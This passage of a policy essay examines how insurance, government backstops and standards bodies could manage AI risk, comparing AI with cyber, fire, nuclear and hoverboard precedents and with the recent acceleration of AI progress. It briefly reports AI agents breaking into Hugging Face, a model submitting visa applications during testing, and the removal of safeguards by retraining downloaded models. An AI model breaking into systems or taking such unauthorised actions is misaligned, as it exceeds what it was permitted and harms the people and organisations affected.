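Exclusions can also create demand for specialist policies that set conditions. AIUC, which requires clients to hold its own certificate, covers up to $50 million per client. Armilla, backed by Lloyd's insurers, covers up to $25 million for errors, false statements and other failures of AI systems. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy that pays if a particular AI system exceeds an error rate agreed with the client. The agreed rate comes close to a product standard because both sides can check it, but this approach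 works best for a system with one well-defined task.

The largest developers need far more cover than insurers will sell them. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for new AI risks, while it and its competitors face lawsuits for billions of dollars. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

Developers also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with an exception for intellectual property claims. If a hospital's AI system gives a wrong dose, the hospital may therefore bear most of the cost. Its insurer can require the hospital to check doses but has no contract with the company that trained the model.

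### How one fault can produce a thousand claims

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI failure in a given year. The insurer should expect ten claims, or $10 million in losses. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the total varies from year to year, is

√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $3.1 million

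Now suppose all 1,000 clients use the same model, and only a fault in that model can cause a loss. Each client still has a 1% chance of losing $1 million, but either every client has a loss or none does.

| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $3.1 million | $99 million |
| Chance of a year with no claims | 0.004% | 99% |
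| Loss in a very bad year | About $20 million | $1 billion |

$20 million would cover all claims in more than 99.8% of years if failures were independent, but only 2% of the claims when a fault occurred that caused the failures together.

This difference affects the price. Each client would have to pay $10,000 a year to cover expected losses. Suppose investors also want 8% a year on the money the insurer keeps in reserve beyond its premiums. If failures are independent, the reserve is about $10 million, which adds $800 to each premium. If they share a cause, it is $990 million, which adds about $79,000. Clients would then pay almost $90,000 a year for $1 million of cover against a 1% risk, and most would probably refuse. An insurer could reduce the cost by also covering unrelated risks such as storms, or by paying other insurers to take part of the loss, but only if those insurers had the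 capacity.

Real AI risks fall between these extremes, because some failures come from a shared model and others from how one company set it up. Three developers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. If the 1,000 clients were divided evenly among three models with independent faults, the loss from one fault would fall only to about $333 million, while the chance of at least one fault would rise to 3%.

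Fire insurers had the same problem with city-wide fires. An insurer that had sold most of its policies in Chicago would have faced claims from many clients at once after the great fire of 1871. It could reduce that risk by also selling policies in Boston and New York, and it could tell from addresses which buildings stood close together. An AI insurer would have to ask which model each client uses, and the client may not know, because a software supplier can change the model behind its product.

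The AIUC plan recommends that insurers exclude, for now, losses caused by a fault at the model developer. This would keep specialist policies affordable but remove much of the insurer's reason to press for safer models. The insurer would still have reason to make a client limit what an AI agent can spend.

### What cyber insurers did about security

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is a recent test of whether insurers make a new technology safer. In October 2012, the U.S. Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand the market. Government and industry hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which defences worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. People also expected yearly renewals to help insurers keep up with attackers.

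Daniel Schwarcz, an insurance law scholar, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, concluded in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that as the cyber insurance market grew, insurers did little to strengthen their clients' security.

They give several reasons. Insurers lacked data because American law required companies to report breaches of personal information but not most other attacks. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to new ones. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, surprised insurers, who then doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

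Insurers also couldn't see how well their clients protected themselves. Most relied on long questionnaires. A client could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a client's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid the same premium as one that didn't.

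Cyber insurers could have checked customers' security more thoroughly, but they risked driving those customers away. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff describe pressure from clients and brokers to keep assessments light. Insurers didn't always learn much from claims either. The lawyers they provided after an attack sometimes didn't want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff might use it in court. In the 1880s, by contrast, merchants and mill owners had to show fire inspectors their wiring.

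This evidence explains why insurers had little influence. Comparing breaches at similar companies with and without insurance would test that influence more directly. But if premiums don't depend on security, insurers can hardly be rewarding good security with lower premiums.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with chatbots and AI agents, whose failures are varied and often hidden. They are more hopeful about self-driving cars, because crashes are visible and frequent enough to count. For most other AI risks, they want government to require audits and tests as well as incident reports.

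### The case that AI insurers could do better

CSIS accepts much of this criticism but argues that cyber insurers failed to improve security because they had no good way to verify clients' defences, no shared record of incidents and no common standards to audit against. It says government and industry could build all three for AI from the start, for example through a national incident database and licensed verifiers.

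Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously, partly with help from cloud companies, and widely require controls such as multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also links insurers' worries to the spread of multi-factor authentication. Companies had other reasons to adopt it, so it is hard to know how much insurers contributed.

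It is also unclear whether AI has an equivalent safeguard. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally claims standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company plans to sell evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she has a commercial interest in the claim. But it is plausible, since a second login check won't stop an authorised agent from misunderstanding its instructions.

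Trout adds that even crude prices can help. If premiums rise with how much AI a company uses, the company has a reason to use less where the risk outweighs the benefit. But it has no extra reason to make each use safer, which is what a safety standard is supposed to achieve.

The most encouraging precedent is the Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists used insurers' files to develop safer practices. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Medicine improved in other ways over those decades, so the project can't be credited with the whole reduction. But it turned claims into advice and rewarded people who followed it, which cyber insurers mostly failed to do.

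Anaesthetists had a professional society that could run the project, and patients' bodies didn't change every few months, as AI systems can. AI insurers would have to cooperate with their competitors. According to the AIUC plan, insurers prefer to keep loss data to themselves and don't always share it even where competition law allows them to. Better tools would therefore solve only part of the problem that Schwarcz and Wolff describe. Insurers would also need a reason to use those tools when a rival offers the same cover with fewer questions.

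### When government pays for the largest losses

Governments have stepped in before when one event could cause larger losses than private insurers would cover. The United States passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because insurers wouldn't fully cover nuclear power stations. Britain created Pool Re, a shared fund for terrorism insurance, in 1993 after bombings in London. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Lenders often required such cover, so major building projects stalled, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share future losses with insurers.

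CSIS wants to adapt the nuclear arrangement for AI but explains why it is hard to copy. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, all under one regulator, and an accident happens in one place. Companies have built AI models into millions of business processes, so after a widespread failure, officials would have to decide which losses came from the model and which from the companies using it.

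A backstop also weakens the insurer's incentive to prevent losses. In the example with one shared cause, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If government paid everything above $100 million, the insurer's expected loss would fall to $1 million and taxpayers would bear the other $9 million. The insurer would gain only a tenth as much from preventing the fault. Government could restore some of the incentive by charging for its protection or requiring safeguards. The incentive matters more for AI than for terrorism, because developers can reduce the chance of a fault in their own models, while a building's owner can do little to prevent an attack.

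Developers could also insure one another. Trout proposes a mutual like those of the New England mill owners. Its members would share the cost of a disaster, so each would have a reason to check the others. If developers didn't form one voluntarily, government could require them to carry catastrophe cover. Trout would not let them meet that requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive is not independent enough to refuse its owner. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) also proposes mandatory private insurance for developers of the most advanced models, as the first of three tiers.

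Nuclear power offers some evidence that insurers can price risk and encourage safer practice. Trout reports that insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. After the Three Mile Island accident, the operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants, with support from a mutual insurer, and serious incidents became much rarer. Federal regulators were also supervising the plants, so the improvement can't be credited to insurers alone. A mutual insurer for AI companies would have only a few large members, who might be reluctant to punish one another.

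Yudkowsky worries most that AI will cause human extinction. No insurer or government could compensate anyone for that, because no one would be alive to receive the money. Insurance could help only indirectly, if precautions against smaller disasters also made extinction less likely.

### Evidence that would show whether insurers help

The clearest evidence that insurers' requirements work would be lower losses among clients whose insurers hold them to a standard. Simply comparing certified companies with others could mislead, because careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate. An insurer could avoid this by introducing the requirement for a randomly chosen half of its clients a year before the rest.

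Such a trial would need many clients. If 1% normally have a serious AI loss each year and the standard halves that rate, the insurer would need about 4,700 clients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 4,700

Several insurers would probably have to combine their data. The calculation also assumes that losses are independent, so the trial would provide little evidence about a once-in-a-century fault that affects everyone at the same time.

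Researchers could get an answer sooner by asking insurers to quote premiums for two companies with the same revenue, industry and use of AI, where only one tests its agents and limits what they can do. If Schwarcz and Wolff are right, the quotes would be similar. If insurers charged the safer company much less, or refused to cover the other one until it improved, they would at least be trying to regulate AI. Regulators could also track how many companies whose policies exclude AI buy cover elsewhere, and what they have to change to get it.

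## Whether standards can be revised as fast as AI changes

A lesson from a failure protects people only when it changes the products they use. That requires someone to notice the failure, find its cause, write a rule, get it adopted, and repair or replace products already in use. Each step takes time, and a system that is quick at one may be very slow at another.

Almost ten years passed between the CPSC's request on arc faults and a rule taking effect. Engineers spent most of that time developing a device that could recognise an arc and agreeing on tests for it, so a shorter code cycle would not have saved much time.

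A new rule takes even longer to spread through the housing stock, because the code mostly applies to new construction. In the 1970s, a year's new homes made up about 2.4% of American housing. If builders kept up that rate and nobody altered or demolished an old home, the share of homes built before a given rule would be 0.976^n after n years, falling to a half in 28 years and a tenth in 95.

AI developers can avoid most of this delay with a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and which customers use over the internet. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update for all users within days. But unlike a socket, which keeps the design that passed inspection, a model may regain a fault in its next version that the developer had removed, so someone has to check every version.

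Downloadable models are more like old wiring. Once people have copied a model, its developer can't recall the copies, and anyone who has one can retrain it to remove its safeguards. An electrician can find old wiring when a house is renovated, but nobody knows where all the copies of a model are.

### Hoverboards: from fires to a standard in 79 days

Electrical standards can change quickly when the danger is obvious. In late 2015, people reported that the batteries of hoverboards, which are self-balancing electric scooters, were catching fire. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) received 52 reports of fires between 1 December 2015 and 17 February 2016, according to In Compliance Magazine's *CPSC Issues Notice on Hoverboards*. The fires did more than $2 million of damage and destroyed two homes.

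UL announced in January 2016 that it would accept hoverboards for testing, as Consumerist's *Hoverboards That Don't Comply With UL Safety Standards Now Considered Defective, Hazardous* (2016) reported. It published its requirements, UL 2272, within weeks. *In Compliance Magazine* dates them to February, while CPSC's *Hoverboard Safety Alert* treats 29 January as the earliest date anyone could have bought a compliant board.

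On 18 February, the CPSC's acting head of compliance wrote to makers, importers and shops, urging them to make sure their hoverboards met UL 2272, which he described as a voluntary standard (Howell, 2016). In practice they had little choice, because the government could seize defective boards at the border or have them recalled. ABC7 Chicago's *CPSC* (2016) reported the next day that no hoverboard on the market met the standard.

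The letter came 79 days after the start of the CPSC's count. Some fires may have happened earlier, so the full delay was probably a little longer.

UL could move this fast partly because UL 2272 was an outline of investigation, like UL 3115 for products that contain AI, and needed no committee vote. The hazard was also narrow. Product Law Perspective, a legal blog, explains that UL 2272 covers the electrical drive, battery and charger but not the product's overall safety, so a rider could still fall off a board that met it.

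Hoverboards that people already owned remained a danger. When the CPSC replaced its letter two years later, Kaye (2018) described a fire that local officials blamed on a charging hoverboard that did not meet the standard. He wrote that compliance significantly reduces the risk.

The table compares both electrical cases with the AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

| Step | Arc faults | Hoverboard fires | Hugging Face break-in |
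|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | National fire statistics; CPSC request in 1992 | 52 reports from 1 December 2015 | Made public on 16 July 2026 |
| Finding the cause | Engineers already knew that arcs start fires | Investigators soon suspected the batteries | Outside findings on 26 August |
| Writing the rule | Product standard in February 1999 | January or February 2016 | California agencies began work after an order on 18 September |
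| Adopting it | In force for new homes from January 2002 | CPSC letter of 18 February 2016 | Not yet |
| Replacing what is in use | Decades | Old boards stayed in homes | OpenAI can change its own hosted models at once |

Investigators described the agents' behaviour within about six weeks, which is fast for such a complicated event. But by early December, almost five months after the attack, California still had no new test requirement in response. UL's hoverboard standard took about half as long. UL knew it had to address battery fires, while California's agencies first have to decide which behaviour to test for and how.

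### How fast the models change

Hoverboards changed little while UL wrote its tests, but AI models can change a great deal in that time and may now be improving faster than before.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had before late 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR reached this figure after a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

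The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Suppose a three-year cycle suited the old pace. The table shows how much progress would now happen in one cycle, and how short the cycle would have to be to contain the same amount of progress as before.

| Speed-up | Progress in three years, measured in years at the old pace | Cycle with the same progress as before |
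|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 33 months |
| 1.4 | 4.2 | 26 months |
| 2.0 | 6.0 | 18 months |
| 2.9 | 8.7 | 12 months |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic's researchers must have sped up much more than its models. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's abilities depend on both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
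2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up must keep growing just to hold the new pace. By now it may be about ten times.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times. People who write standards could use the same AI tools to draft and check tests. But these tools would help them less, because public comment and committee votes depend on people who have other jobs and need time to read.

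Model releases are a simpler measure of how fast AI changes. The newsletter Understanding AI compares models by the longest programming tasks they can complete, measured by the time a person would need. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete tasks of about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks of about 12 hours, 180 times as long. Both releases, and those of o1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 between them, would have fit within one three-year code cycle.

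These are only the models the newsletter picked out. Anthropic alone released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, or about one every two and a half months. At that rate, it would release about 14 versions in a three-year cycle.

Epoch AI, a research group, found an earlier change of pace in April 2024, when the best score on its index of AI abilities began growing almost twice as fast. A committee that had adjusted its schedule to that change might have had to adjust it again within two years.

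A new model doesn't always need a new rule. A ban on unauthorised payments, for example, applies to weak and strong agents alike. The test of whether an agent follows the rule is more likely to go out of date, because a stronger agent may get around a limit in ways a weaker one never tried. METR staff also report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). If a committee spends two years agreeing on a test, the test may already be out of date for the newest models.

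### Europe's missing standards

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in two stages, on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The Act states these duties in general terms. European standards bodies write the technical details that companies can follow to show compliance, but these bodies did not finish in time.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed the duties. Systems for uses such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and AI in products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a delay of one year. The law cites late standards and guidance, and the slow creation of national authorities, as the reasons. According to the law firm Garrigues, it took effect on 27 July, six days before the first old deadline.

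The European Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other tools, because companies would otherwise face high costs without knowing how to comply. This postponement was not prompted by an AI failure.

The same law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Harm did prompt this change, since legislators cited the widespread use of such systems after the AI Act was adopted. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the ban applies from 2 December 2026, about four months after the law took effect. Legislators could prohibit a harmful use much sooner than standards bodies could agree on how to test a hiring system.

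Europe has also exempted some existing AI systems from its new rules, much as electrical codes exempt old wiring. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new dates can stay on sale without certification unless its design changes significantly, which would bring it under the full rules. Developers who update their systems often will probably lose this exemption soon, but others may avoid a major safety improvement because it would require certification.

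### Deadlines at the White House

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for all AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. They had no dates at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines that the companies agreed to in December:

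| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have standards four months after signing, far sooner than Europe. But each company will write its own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they are due a month before the standards they might check.

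The accord came two months after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the break-in prompted it. There is better evidence linking a failure to the first action of the government's AI task force. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October the task force was telling AI companies to report incidents. Officials had responded quickly to what seems to have been a small failure, as the electrical insurers did with minor burn-outs. Their response could help people notice the next failure, but it didn't include a test that would help prevent one.

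### Companies' own policies

A company can revise its own safety policy without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. The version that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

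In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing, quoted by Cotra, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The threshold is based on an anticipated danger, so no accident had to happen first, which is what critics of learning by trial and error ask for. However, a company that writes its own threshold can also raise it later.

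Outside assessment took longer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date, and Anthropic had released at least one newer model by then.

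### Fixed duties and changeable tests

The most common answer to these delays is to put lasting duties in law and let experts revise the tests often. For example, a law could require that an AI agent never exceed its permissions, while a separate document listed the current tests for this. Electrical safety already works somewhat like this. Cities require ground-fault interrupters, and UL revises the tests for them separately.

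The European Union's ban on sexual images is an example of such a duty. It applies to systems that could foreseeably produce the images, even if that is not their purpose, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A provider might filter the training data, check the model's output or train the model to refuse. When engineers find a better filter, the required safeguards can improve without a new vote in parliament.

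The ban also applies differently to hosted and downloadable models. A provider that runs its model on its own platform may have to watch for misuse and correct it. A provider whose model anyone can download is expected to make only the corrections that are reasonable for that kind of release. Since that provider can do little after release, testing beforehand matters more.

But a duty has little effect until somebody has written the test, as Europe's postponement shows. The EU had allowed for substitutes, such as common specifications and guidance, but these were late too. To avoid such delays, a laboratory could follow UL's approach to hoverboards and publish a provisional test within weeks, which a committee could improve later.

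Frequent revision also makes it easier for an interested party to bend a standard to suit itself. A small group that revises tests every few months would be easier to influence than the NFPA's large committee, because a developer would need to persuade only a few people and outsiders would have little time to object. But a group that excluded developers might write poor tests, because developers employ many of the people who understand the newest models.

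Changing tests are also harder to audit. A standard updated quarterly, such as AIUC-1, could have 12 versions within one electrical code cycle. Suppose models fail 5% of trials one year and 2% the next, after the test changed. The models may have become safer, or the test may have become easier. The testers could find out by running both versions on the same models. If those models fail 5% of the old trials and 2% of the new ones, the change in the test explains the whole improvement.

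Some simple rules would reduce both problems. The group could publish the reason for each change, including any incident behind it, and give an independent auditor the old tests, including any that must stay secret. It could tighten a test immediately but loosen one only after public comment and a full committee vote. Tightening can also favour one company, for example if only its product can pass, so every quick change should expire unless the full committee later approves it. With these limits, frequent revision seems better for AI tests than a three-year cycle, which would leave inspectors using tests that were outdated for many newer models.

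### How short a delay would be short enough

To measure whether standards are keeping pace, researchers could record the date of each step in the response to every serious failure. The most useful figure would be the time from the first known case until the remedy covers, say, 90% of use. An update to a hosted model could reach that level the same day, while a fix for a downloadable model might never reach it.

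The acceptable delay depends on the harm. The World Internet Conference recommends quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and continued monitoring for those that build up slowly. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing before release, limits set in advance and a way to shut the system down.

For frequent harms, a reasonable target is to have the new test ready before the next major release, so that the next model doesn't repeat the failure. Anthropic has recently put out major releases about every two and a half months, which is roughly the 79 days UL took to respond to the hoverboard hazard. Standards bodies would therefore have to work routinely as fast as UL did on one narrow and obvious hazard.

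A shorter delay would also prevent many failures. If a widely used model fails dangerously ten times a day, it will fail 790 times before a remedy that takes 79 days, and almost 11,000 times before one that takes three years.

Yearly revision might be enough for slow harms if surveys or comparisons between versions detect them. If a failure could be irreversible, the rule has to exist before the release, because even a quick revision afterwards would come too late.

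The measurements should include failures that nobody has fixed yet. Suppose a standards body learns of ten failures, fixes four within 60 days and still has no remedy for the other six a year later. If it counted only the four it fixed, its average time to a remedy would be at most 60 days, even though most of the failures had gone unfixed for a year.
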